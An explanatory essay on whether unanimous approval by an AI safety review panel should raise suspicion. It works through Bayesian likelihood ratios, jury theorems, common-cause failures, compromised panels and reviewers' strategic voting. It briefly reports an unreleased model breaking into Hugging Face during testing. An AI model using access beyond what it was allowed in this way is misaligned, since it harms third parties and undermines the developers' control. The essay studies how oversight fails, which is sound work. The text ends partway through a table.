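# Should unanimous confidence in an AI safety review raise suspicion?

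## What a safety review decides and how agreement counts as evidence

In a safety review, people or AI systems judge whether an AI system is safe enough to train further, use or release. AI companies hold these reviews before they launch a new model, usually with more than one reviewer, because one person can easily miss something. Suppose nine reviewers all approve a new model. What has the company learned?

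Unanimity here means only that every reviewer returns the same verdict, whether their reasons are good, bad or missing. When nine competent reviewers find no reason to stop, their agreement can suggest that the model is probably safe. But the company would see the same result if all nine had read one flawed test report, or if the most senior reviewer had spoken first and the others had gone along.

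### Three kinds of review

The nine reviewers might be doing quite different jobs. One job is to check a written risk assessment, in which a company describes what a model can do and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, presents its case on misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as a series of numbered claims, such as "expected harm from known misalignment is low". It also includes a review of the assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude, so not every reviewer is a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a comparable section on severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) uses the term "safety case" for an assessable argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. A reviewer who approves a document like this is approving an argument, and may never have used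 the model.

A red team works with the system itself, attacking it to find out how it fails. Its sign-off means that the testers tried and found nothing bad enough to block the release. But the system can change while they are testing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an outside test of an OpenAI model for biological misuse. The testers got access on October 26, 2026 and delivered their final report on November 13, four days before the public release. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate screening software switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. A reviewer who approved the model in late October would therefore have been judging a different version from one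 who approved it in mid-November.

Internal safety boards are groups of staff who weigh the assessments and test results and either recommend or decide what to do. Board members learn much of what they know about a model from other people's documents, so nine votes may rest on two or three pieces of underlying work.

### Who advises and who decides

At the large laboratories, the reviewers often don't make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can say yes or no, or it can ask for further evaluation or stronger protections.

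Those rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI is replacing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that two events had prompted the rewrite. OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was still using the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, a September 1 post that placed Astra at the critical level for cybersecurity. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind these assessments in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

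Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The company then collects internal comments, focusing on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and usually asks trusted outsiders too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps govern the company, normally hear of the decision afterwards. However, both must explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway. The Trust can also demand an external review and must approve the reviewers, whom Anthropic will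 ask to state where they disagree. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

Google is less clear about who decides whether to release a model. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't name that body, but it may be the Google DeepMind Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases" according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin, which seems fair because the section is only one paragraph long.

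Neither Anthropic's procedure for risk reports nor Google's governance section contains a voting rule. "Everyone approved" can therefore mean only that nobody submitted an objection strong enough to stop the decision-makers.

### What one approval is worth

Probability theory can quantify how strongly an approval supports the claim that a model is safe. Before the review, the company has an estimate of how likely the model is to be safe, called the *prior*. After hearing the verdict, it should have a new estimate, called the *posterior*. How much the estimate should change depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the verdict is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe.

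Take a reviewer who approves 80% of safe systems and, by mistake, 20% of unsafe ones. (These are invented figures, chosen to keep the sums easy.) An approval from this reviewer is 80/20 = 4 times as probable for a safe system as for an unsafe one, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' rule, written in odds, then says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the company began with even odds that the model was safe, the approval raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If it began by thinking the model only 10% likely to be safe, the approval raises the odds from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. So a company's confidence after the same approval depends on what it believed beforehand. A reviewer who approves everything has a ratio of 100/100 = 1, so that approval shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

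If a second reviewer has the same record and works independently of the first, both will approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of safe systems and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of unsafe ones. The ratio for the pair is 64/4 = 16. Each further independent approval multiplies the ratio by 4.

| Independent approvals | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety from a 50% prior | Probability of safety from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
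| 1 | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 2 | 16 | 94% | 64% |
| 9 | 262,144 | over 99.999% | over 99.99% |

On these figures, nine approvals would make the company nearly certain that the system is safe, almost regardless of how confident it was beforehand. That is surprisingly strong evidence from reviewers who each approve one in five unsafe systems, and it depends entirely on the assumption that their judgments are independent.

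### When approvals do not multiply

The multiplication requires *conditional independence*, which means that, given the truth about the system, one reviewer's error makes another's no more likely. Good reviewers will still agree often, because they are all tracking the same truth. If half of all systems are safe, the reviewer above approves 50% of systems overall, but 68% of the systems that an equally good colleague has approved. However, the reviewer should still approve only 20% of the unsafe systems that fooled the colleague. If one reviewer just copies the other's verdict, the pair approves 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and the ratio is back to 4.

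Besides copying, reviewers can lose independence through a *common-cause failure*, one hidden fault that pushes them all to the same verdict regardless of the truth. The fault could be a test that silently failed to run or a wrong estimate that everyone accepted. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. All reviewers who relied on that estimate would have shared its error, however many there were.

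Even a rare fault of this kind makes unanimous approval much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that in 99 reviews out of 100 the nine reviewers judge independently, exactly as before, and that in the remaining one a hidden fault leads all nine to approve. A safe system now gets nine approvals in about 14% of reviews. An unsafe one gets them in about 1%, nearly always because of the fault. The likelihood ratio drops from 262,144 to about 14, which is less than two approvals from independent reviewers would provide. It drops so far because nine independent reviewers would all pass an unsafe system only about once in two million reviews, while the fault makes them do so once in a hundred.

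In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to what they call an overall safety assessment, the final judgement of how likely a system is to be safe given all the evidence. If the assessors misjudge how the pieces of evidence relate to each other, the assessment can be badly wrong even though no single piece is.

### What the reviewers agreed on, and when

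Nine identical verdicts can reflect very different levels of confidence. If the question is only whether the model is more likely safe than not, nine reviewers might all vote yes while each putting the chance of safety at just 60%. If each began at even odds and reached 60% on separate evidence, each contributes a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the nine ratios multiply to about 38, or a 97% probability that the model is safe. If all nine reached 60% by reading the same test report, the company has grounds for only 60% confidence. Likewise, nine reviewers who each say 95% may each have separate evidence or may all be relying on the same report.

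It also matters whether the reviewers agreed before or after they talked. Nine verdicts written down before any discussion at least come from nine separate readings of the material. After a discussion, eight of the reviewers may be deferring to the ninth. Discussion can improve the verdicts, for example when one reviewer points out a failed test that the others overlooked, but the company can no longer tell from the number of votes how many separate judgements it has.

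Signatures on a consensus report show that each reviewer accepted its wording, whereas a unanimous vote records each reviewer's position. A reviewer with real doubts may sign after getting a caveat into the text, or because refusing alone seems pointless. Under Anthropic's procedure, the two people who decide receive the internal comments along with the report, so an objection left out of the agreed text can still reach them.

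### Two questions to keep apart

People who call unanimous approval suspicious may mean that it makes a faulty review more likely, or that it makes the system less likely to be safe. The example with the hidden fault shows that one of these claims can be true while the other is false.

In that example, nine approvals raise the chance that the hidden fault is at work from 1% to about 13%, because the fault always produces unanimity, while honest independent review does so fairly rarely, even for safe systems. So the company has good reason to become more suspicious of the review. But with a prior of 50% that the model is safe, the same approvals also raise that probability to about 93%.

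Unanimity counts against the model itself only if the likelihood ratio is below 1, meaning that complete agreement is more common for unsafe systems than for safe ones. This could happen, since a company might put more pressure on its reviewers when a model has problems and a launch date is close. But it is a much stronger claim than that reviews sometimes go wrong, and it needs its own evidence. If it is true, unanimity is a reason to hold the model back rather than just check the review.

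There are three views on how to read the nine approvals. The first is that agreement is evidence of safety, and more agreement is more evidence. Its classic support is Condorcet's theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why large groups of independent, better-than-chance voters are usually right. The second is that complete agreement is a warning sign, because real reviewers make scattered mistakes, so a lack of any dissent suggests that something other than the truth produced the agreement. The third is that the tally means little until we know how the reviewers came to agree.

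## The view that agreement among reviewers makes safety more likely

People can treat unanimous approval as evidence of safety without believing that panels are infallible. Most companies would lower their estimate of a model's safety if one of nine reviewers objected, and a company that does so must also raise its estimate if nobody objects. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is safe, expects an objection in a quarter of such reviews, and would lower its estimate to 50% if it heard one. It must then raise its estimate to 90% if nobody objects, because a quarter of 50% plus three quarters of 90% is 80%. If it expected to lose confidence whether or not anyone objected, its initial estimate of 80% was too high.

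This argument assumes that an objection is evidence that the model is unsafe. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that a little dissent doesn't count against many scientific theories, because it suggests that the experts who agree weren't just following one another. But where the assumption holds, nine approvals without an objection must be some evidence that the model is safe, and the oldest result on group judgement suggests that they can be strong evidence.

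### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published his theorem on groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, among groups with an odd number of voters (which avoids ties), larger groups are more likely to reach the right answer, and their chance of doing so approaches 100% as they grow.

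If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly three are right in 20.5% of cases, four in 41.0% and all five in 32.8%, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. With nine reviewers, the figure is 98.0%. The group is right more often than any one member because it fails only when most members err on the same case, which is rare when errors are independent.

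A unanimous verdict deserves more trust than a bare majority. Each approval from an 80% reviewer multiplies the odds of safety by 4, and each objection divides them by 4, so *k* approvals from *n* reviewers have a likelihood ratio of 4^(2*k* − *n*). A 5–4 vote to approve has a ratio of 4, the same as a single reviewer's approval. An 8–1 vote has a ratio of 4⁷ = 16,384, and a 9–0 vote has a ratio of 4⁹ = 262,144. On this account, more agreement is always stronger evidence, and switching one reviewer from approval to objection weakens it by a factor of 16. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* gives the general formula for votes in a court, but only to show how it fails when someone may have forced the judges to agree. Dewan thinks this danger explains why the ancient Sanhedrin acquitted defendants whom every judge had voted to convict.

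Independence is the assumption that real reviewers are least likely to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, they still share evidence, methods and ways of thinking, which make them right or wrong together. One repair is to require only that reviewers be independent given their shared circumstances, so that among people reading the same test report, one reader's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But some test reports mislead nearly everyone who reads them, and reviewers then do worse than chance, which violates Condorcet's other assumption.

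A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann avoids this problem by assuming only that reviewers face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Adding reviewers still makes the majority more likely to be right, but only up to the chance that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither answer. Suppose the evidence is sound in nine reviews out of ten and misleading in the tenth. If each reviewer is right 87.5% of the time when the evidence is sound and 12.5% of the time when it is misleading, each is right 80% of the time overall.

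| Reviewers | Majority right if fully independent | Majority right if evidence misleads in one review out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 88.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.8% |
| Ever more | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

If the evidence misleads equally often about safe and unsafe systems, nine approvals have a likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 262,144. That still raises the probability of safety from 50% to 90%. So agreement among reviewers can make safety more likely even when they share evidence, as long as that evidence is right more often than it is wrong.

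### Separate evidence and extremised forecasts

Reviewers may give probabilities instead of votes, and the usual way to combine probabilities is to average them. If nine reviewers all say 60%, the average is 60%, even when their separate evidence would together justify 97%. Forecasting researchers therefore often *extremise* an average, which means pushing it closer to 0 or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

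t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast and a sets the strength of the push. This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. With a = 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%.

Average forecasts need extremising, or pushing toward 0% or 100%, partly because of noise. If the best available estimate is 99%, a careless forecaster can overshoot by at most one point but can undershoot by many, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. Baron and colleagues were surprised to find that extremising also improved the median, or middle forecast, which shouldn't have this problem. They suggest that forecasters keep their forecasts moderate because they know they are missing information. Each of them is right to be cautious, but if they are missing different information, the group knows more than any member, and someone who could see all the evidence could be much more confident.

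They illustrated the method with forecasts from nearly 2,000 people on 80 questions about international events, each with two possible outcomes. The best value of a for averages was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as more expert and 3.08 among the rest. For medians, it was 1.78 and 2.34. They scored the results with the Brier score, which measures squared error, so lower is better. Extremising improved the experts' average from 0.187 to 0.148 and the non-experts' from 0.196 to 0.139, so the non-experts ended up ahead. The gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers fitted a to the same questions they scored.

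Satopää and Ungar (2015) reach a similar conclusion from theory. They show that a weighted average is never the best way to combine differing forecasts, because it doesn't behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information.

How far to push the combined estimate depends on how much of the evidence is separate. If all the forecasters had started from even odds and held entirely different evidence, the right value of a would have been roughly the number of forecasters. Several hundred people answered a typical question, but the best values were only about 2 or 3. Overconfidence may explain part of the gap, but much of the forecasters' evidence probably overlapped. A company that treated nine matching estimates as fully independent would set a to about 9, well above the values that worked best for these forecasters.

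The starting point also matters because, according to *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, extremising should move an average forecast away from the base rate, which isn't necessarily 50%. Suppose 90% of the models that reach review are safe, and nine reviewers who started from that figure each estimate an 80% chance that a particular model is safe. Asked whether it is more likely safe than not, all nine vote yes. But each has found something that counts against the model, and if they found nine separate things, the combined probability of safety is below 1%. Across several real data sets, the method in that paper made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. It did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate, so forecasts that all fall on the same side are better candidates for extremising.

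### Agreement after honest discussion

Reviewers usually talk to each other, unlike the voters in Condorcet's model. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on.

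Suppose two reviewers both start out 50% confident that a system is safe. One reads an encouraging red-team report and says 80%, while the other finds a weak safeguard and says 33%. Each can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the other's number. The likelihood ratio is 4 for the report and ½ for the weak safeguard. Multiplying these gives odds of 2 to 1, so both reviewers end at 67%. If both had reached 80% on separate evidence, both would end at 94%.

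Reviewers who still disagree after a full discussion must therefore have started from different priors or be giving too little weight to each other's evidence. On this reasoning, unanimity at the end of a review is not a defect, because honest discussion between reasonable people should lead to agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar process in which members share their sources during discussion, so their judgements may converge while each is based on more information.

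But after such a discussion, nobody should multiply the final votes as if they were independent. Each estimate already takes into account everything the other reviewers knew, so if all nine reviewers say 94%, the combined estimate is also 94%.

Aumann's theorem also guarantees only agreement, not accuracy. Suppose a model is safe only if two settings match, and each reviewer has checked one of them. Either setting alone is uninformative, so both reviewers say 50%. They agree at once and would learn nothing by repeating their estimates, although comparing what they found would settle the question. The argument from honest discussion therefore holds only if reviewers start from similar priors and share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

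### Whether dependent opinions add weight

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence an approval adds when one reviewer has relied on another. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, quotes Thomas Kelly's statement of the usual view, that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". If Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, their matching answers seem to be no better evidence than hers alone.

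Jennifer Lackey rejects this as a general principle. Chad may have checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least checked that she is reliable, and in either case his agreement gives an outsider some new information. If he copied blindly, his answer adds nothing, but Lackey thinks his irrationality explains that without a special principle about dependence, because it means he is not Beth's equal as a judge.

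Barnett answers with a case in which nobody copies or is irrational. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. If they all call a chicken male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had spoken. According to Barnett, how much agreement counts depends on whether an outsider could have predicted it. Nine reviewers who each approve any model that scores above the same cutoff on the same test will predictably agree, even if they have never met.

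Predictable agreement isn't always worthless, since good judges often agree because they are both right. Barnett's test for full independence is therefore conditional independence, meaning that once the right answer is known, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. Panels of AI judges often fail this test because their errors are correlated. If two people pass it and are each right five times out of six, their agreement raises the chance that they are right from 83% to 96%.

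Lackey's careful copier falls in between. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad starts from Beth's answer and has a 50% chance of catching a mistake in it. If he never changes a correct answer, the two agree on the right answer in 10 cases out of 12 and on a wrong one in 1 case out of 12, so their agreement is right about 91% of the time. A reviewer who reads a colleague's report critically therefore adds a fair amount of evidence, even without running new tests. Agreement between people with complementary strengths can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent reviewers, because people with complementary strengths seldom make the same mistake.

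The dispute is therefore about how much a reliable reviewer's agreement adds to the evidence that a system is safe. Even the lowest estimate, that it adds nothing, gives no reason to think the system less safe.

### When consensus indicates knowledge

An outsider often can't tell how reliable the reviewers are or who relied on whom. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller suggests asking what best explains the agreement, and trusting it when shared knowledge is a better explanation than luck, a common error or a wish to present a united front. Miller's example of a united front is a 1956 report on radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it hid their wide disagreement about safe doses because they feared that physicists would claim the subject for themselves and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

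Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of agreement. The people who agree must share basic standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their conclusion (*social calibration*). Various lines of evidence must all appear to support the conclusion (*apparent consilience*). And the group must be socially diverse. All three conditions come in degrees, and none requires complete agreement. In a safety review, calibration would fail if one reviewer took "safe" to mean that criminals couldn't misuse the model and another took it to mean the model wouldn't deceive its developers.

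Varied evidence matters because even a varied group can agree on a mistake. Aviezer Tucker had argued that knowledge best explains a consensus if the group is large, free from coercion and too mixed for a common bias to account for the agreement. Miller replies that different biases can lead different people to the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most medical researchers wrongly believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Three separate causes favoured this mistake: a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, bacteria seemed unlikely to live in the stomach given the accepted physiology, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics.

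Varied evidence is not enough unless the people are varied too. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemical analysis of smoke. This consensus would stop being convincing if we learned that tobacco companies had helped to pay for all the studies. By the same standard, a panel made up entirely of a company's own staff would be weak on diversity however many kinds of test it ran, because everyone on it depends on the same employer. Miller's conditions make it more defensible to treat agreement as evidence, but also much less convenient, since the company can no longer judge safety from the vote alone.

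### Easy questions

Even a critic who doubts most unanimous panels should expect unanimity when the question is easy. If nine independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, they all approve a safe system in only 13% of reviews. If they are each right 99% of the time, they all approve it in 91% of reviews, so a dissenting vote is unusual.

Unanimity deserves less suspicion when the reviewers are more reliable. In the earlier example of the hidden fault, nine approvals from reviewers who were each right 80% of the time raised the probability of a fault from 1% to about 13%. With reviewers who were right 99% of the time, it would rise only to about 2%. Dellsén, who generally prefers a consensus with some dissent, accepts a similar limit. The argument for dissent applies only to theories on which experts could plausibly be wrong, which excludes the roughly spherical shape of the Earth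 and the bacterial cause of tuberculosis.

This argument works only if the company has good evidence besides the vote that the question is easy. A long record of correct verdicts on very similar systems would be enough. If the only evidence is that everybody agreed, the reasoning is circular. Reviewers can also mistake a hard question for an easy one, as OpenAI did when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

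### Token objections

A company that routinely distrusted unanimous approval would also give people a reason to avoid unanimous votes. If a 9–0 vote triggers an investigation and an 8–1 vote doesn't, anyone who wants a quick release can arrange for one reviewer to raise a minor complaint. The vote would then look more trustworthy even though no one had examined the model more closely.

Suppose that in one review out of a hundred someone controls the panel and stages an 8–1 vote, while all other panels remain honest. The likelihood ratio for an 8–1 vote drops from 16,384 to about 31. The ratio for a 9–0 vote, which now comes only from honest panels, is 262,144 again. In this case, a company would have more reason to investigate the 8–1 vote than the 9–0 vote.

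*Should We Aim for Consensus?* argues that the opposite rule, requiring scientists to be unanimous or nearly so, harms both their deliberation and its transparency. A conclusion should get its authority from the quality of the deliberation, which improves when there is a minority that the others can't dismiss. A token objector is easy to dismiss and so doesn't improve it.

The case against distrusting unanimity depends on false objections being easy to invent. Dewan argues that they are hard to invent in a court that records every dissent and requires reasons for it. The same should be true of a safety review. A reviewer can write "some concerns about documentation" in a few seconds, but it is much harder to invent a specific fault that colleagues will then try to reproduce.

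## The view that unanimity is itself a warning sign

If complete agreement is a warning sign, an 8–1 vote may be better evidence of safety than a 9–0 vote. One ancient court had a rule to this effect long before anyone could calculate the probabilities.

### The Sanhedrin rule

The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and could convict only by a majority of at least two. The Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 17a) records Rav Kahana's ruling that if all the judges vote to convict, the defendant goes free. According to the Talmud's explanation, translated in Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana*, the court could not convict on the day it heard the evidence because a judge might think of an argument for the defendant overnight. If every judge already thinks the defendant guilty, nobody will look for such an argument, so the delay is useless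 and the court can't convict.

*The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt, 2013) compares later explanations. Zvi Hirsch Chajes, a nineteenth-century scholar, suspected collusion. Judges had to show that they could argue for an impossible conclusion before they joined the court, so if none of them had an argument for the defendant, they weren't doing their job. Judah Loew, writing in the sixteenth century, argued that the court's main task was to look for evidence of innocence, so judges who all voted to convict were not acting as a court. He accepted that some guilty people would go free as a result. Both scholars doubted the trial, but neither argued that a defendant is more likely to be innocent when every judge votes to convict.

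Maimonides, who codified the rule in the twelfth century, described judges who all *open* the case by declaring the defendant guilty. Feldman's *The Many Lessons of Justice Scalia's Favorite Gemara* explains why some scholars emphasize that word. Others had objected that a unanimous verdict reached after a long and open debate ought to be very reliable. That objection doesn't apply if the rule covers only judges who had made up their minds before the debate began. But this reading fits badly with Condorcet's theorem, which works best for votes cast before any discussion.

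Some scholars doubt that the rule ever existed. Later writers credit Meir Halevi Abulafia, a medieval commentator, with reading the Aramaic word for "acquit" as "send away", so that a defendant whom all the judges condemn goes straight to execution. On that reading, unanimity is such strong evidence of guilt that the overnight delay serves no purpose. Feldman warns that the surviving editions of Abulafia don't clearly support this reading. No verdicts exist to settle the matter, because, as Dewan notes, the capital court tried nobody while the law describing it was in force. The rule therefore shows how some careful people thought about unanimity, but not whether they were right.

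### Witnesses who agree too well

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses probability theory to test whether the rule makes sense. Its first example is a Roman-era clay pot found in Britain that is equally likely to have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory can test for a trace element that occurs in British clay, but the test is wrong 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. However, a few potters added large amounts of the element to their clay. Their pots make up 1% of finds. Half of these pots are British, and they test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

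The first few positive results make a British origin more likely, and after five in a row its probability is about 95%. But an ordinary British pot would test positive ten times in a row only 3% of the time, compared with 35% for a pot with the added element. A longer run therefore makes it more likely that the pot contains the added element, in which case the test can't show where it was made. The probability that the pot is British drops to 90% after ten positives and 62% after twenty, then continues back toward 50%.

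Gunn and colleagues then apply the same reasoning to a police line-up of six people. In an experiment they draw on, 52% of witnesses picked out the culprit when he was present. When he was absent, 80% still picked somebody, or about 13% for each innocent person. A line-up can also be biased, for example if only the suspect fits the description. The table shows the probability of guilt on these figures, starting from 50%, if a few line-ups are biased and 90% of witnesses at those line-ups pick the suspect, guilty or not.

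| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | If 1 line-up in 100 is biased | If 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 59% | 97.7% |
| 20 | 50% | 54% |

If 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. The probability of guilt peaks at three witnesses and then falls. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, it peaks at five, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

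However, the probability of guilt never falls below the 50% at which it started. Witnesses at a biased line-up are equally likely to identify an innocent suspect and a guilty one, so their identifications are not evidence either way. If the chance that the line-up was biased starts at 1%, ten identifications raise it to 83%. The police should then have almost no faith in the procedure, but this gives them no reason to think the suspect innocent.

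That changes if bias is more common for one kind of suspect than for the other. Gunn and colleagues note that if 80% of the pots with the added element were British, a long run of positives would bring the probability that the pot is British to 80% instead of 50%. If only 20% of them were British, the same run would lower it to 20%, so agreement would count against the unanimous conclusion.

They also modelled the Sanhedrin, using estimates of how often modern juries make mistakes and assuming that each judge in a biased trial votes to convict 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased and half of the defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt is about 59% after a 23–0 vote to convict, 79% after 22–1 and 95% after 21–2. On these figures the ancient rule looks sensible, and perhaps should also have applied to 22–1 votes.

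### Why one dissent can strengthen a verdict

Dewan's model is simpler and more extreme. He assumes some chance, *c*, that a powerful person has forced the judges to agree or something else has compromised them. If so, they all vote to convict regardless of the truth. He intends the model for committees and boards as well as courts, so approval of an AI system can take the place of conviction.

A safe system can get *n* approvals out of *n* in two ways. Either the panel is honest, which has probability 1 − *c*, and all *n* reviewers are right, which has probability *pⁿ* if each is right with probability *p*. Or the panel is compromised, which has probability *c*, and approval is automatic. The total is (1 − *c*)*pⁿ* + *c*. An unsafe system gets *n* approvals if an honest panel is wrong *n* times over or if the panel is compromised, which gives (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* + *c*. Dividing one by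 the other gives the likelihood ratio for a unanimous panel:

L(n) = [(1 − c)pⁿ + c] / [(1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ + c]

As the panel grows, *pⁿ* and (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* shrink towards zero while *c* stays the same, so the ratio eventually falls towards 1. With nine reviewers who are right 80% of the time and *c* at 1%, the ratio is 14, as in the earlier example of the hidden fault.

A compromised panel in this model never splits, so an 8–1 vote must come from an honest panel and keeps its full ratio of 16,384. The objection counts against the system, but it also shows that the reviewers were free to object, which matters far more. In Dewan's words, the lone dissenter "authenticates" the case. With nine reviewers, an 8–1 vote is stronger evidence than a unanimous one once the chance of a compromised panel exceeds about one in 130,000.

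A company should release a model after an 8–1 vote but hold it back after a 9–0 vote only if the likelihood ratio it requires lies between 14, the ratio for the 9–0 vote, and 16,384, the ratio for the 8–1 vote. Both votes would meet a required ratio of 10, and neither would meet one of 100,000. A company that starts from even odds and wants to be 99% sure the model is safe should release it only after the 8–1 vote, because the 9–0 vote makes it 93% sure and the 8–1 vote over 99.99% sure.

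Dewan argues that the rule also removes the reason to force agreement. A ruler who wants someone convicted gains nothing from a unanimous bench if unanimity frees the defendant. But the court has to commit to the rule in advance, because judges who have just agreed will tend to believe their agreement is genuine.

The model leaves out information cascades, in which later reviewers follow earlier ones and ignore their own evidence. The first few reviewers in a cascade still respond to the facts, so the resulting agreement contains some information, whereas the agreement of Dewan's compromised panel contains none.

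### Rules that require unanimity

Dewan's argument is easy to confuse with a better-known one about juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that requiring a unanimous verdict, as United States federal felony trials do, may not protect the innocent, though many people assume it does. If jurors think strategically, the requirement can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and larger juries can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

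Suppose a company will release a model only if all nine reviewers approve it, and one of them has found a fault. That reviewer's vote makes a difference only if the other eight approve. If the reviewers judge independently and are each right 80% of the time, eight approvals give a likelihood ratio of 65,536 to 1 in favour of safety. The fault divides this by 4, leaving 16,384 to 1. The reviewer may therefore reasonably decide that the others must be right, and approve. But the others can reason the same way about faults they have found, and then nine approvals are very weak evidence of what anyone found.

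Some people do vote like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people made a jury-like decision. When conviction required unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The groups' final decisions matched the theory less well than the individual votes did.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer criticise requiring unanimity to convict, while Dewan considers what the Sanhedrin, which never required it, should have concluded when all its judges voted to convict. The two rules push the last voter in opposite directions. Under the Sanhedrin's rule, a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the defendant. If 22 judges have voted to convict, the last judge can therefore secure a conviction only by voting to acquit, and can save a defendant he believes innocent only by voting to convict. Chaim ibn Attar,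 an eighteenth-century commentator, considered this problem and concluded that judges must vote for what they believe, whatever the effect.

*Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel, 2024) defends an anti-unanimity rule for a different reason, which requires no collusion or hidden fault. Applied to a safety review, its example has nine reviewers who would release a model if three of them had found good signs, while the company wants five. If the company releases any model with at least five approvals, a reviewer who has found a bad sign has a reason to hide it. That reviewer's vote changes the outcome only when exactly four others approve, and four good signs are already enough for the reviewer to want the model released. But if the company commits to rejecting any model with nine approvals, a false approval might turn an 8–1 vote for release into a 9–0 vote that blocks it.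 The company would reject some models that look very safe in order to get honest votes on the doubtful ones.

All of these incentives depend on reviewers knowing exactly how the company will turn votes into a decision, so they should be weaker at Anthropic and Google, whose published procedures contain no voting rule.

### A safety panel of nine

Dewan's assumption that a compromised panel never splits is too strong, because real panels under pressure don't always agree. The table assumes nine reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, and it starts from an even chance that the system is safe and a 1% chance that the panel is compromised. Following Gunn and colleagues, it instead assumes that each member of a compromised panel approves 95% of the time, whether or not the system is safe.

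| Vote | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is safe | Probability that the panel is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
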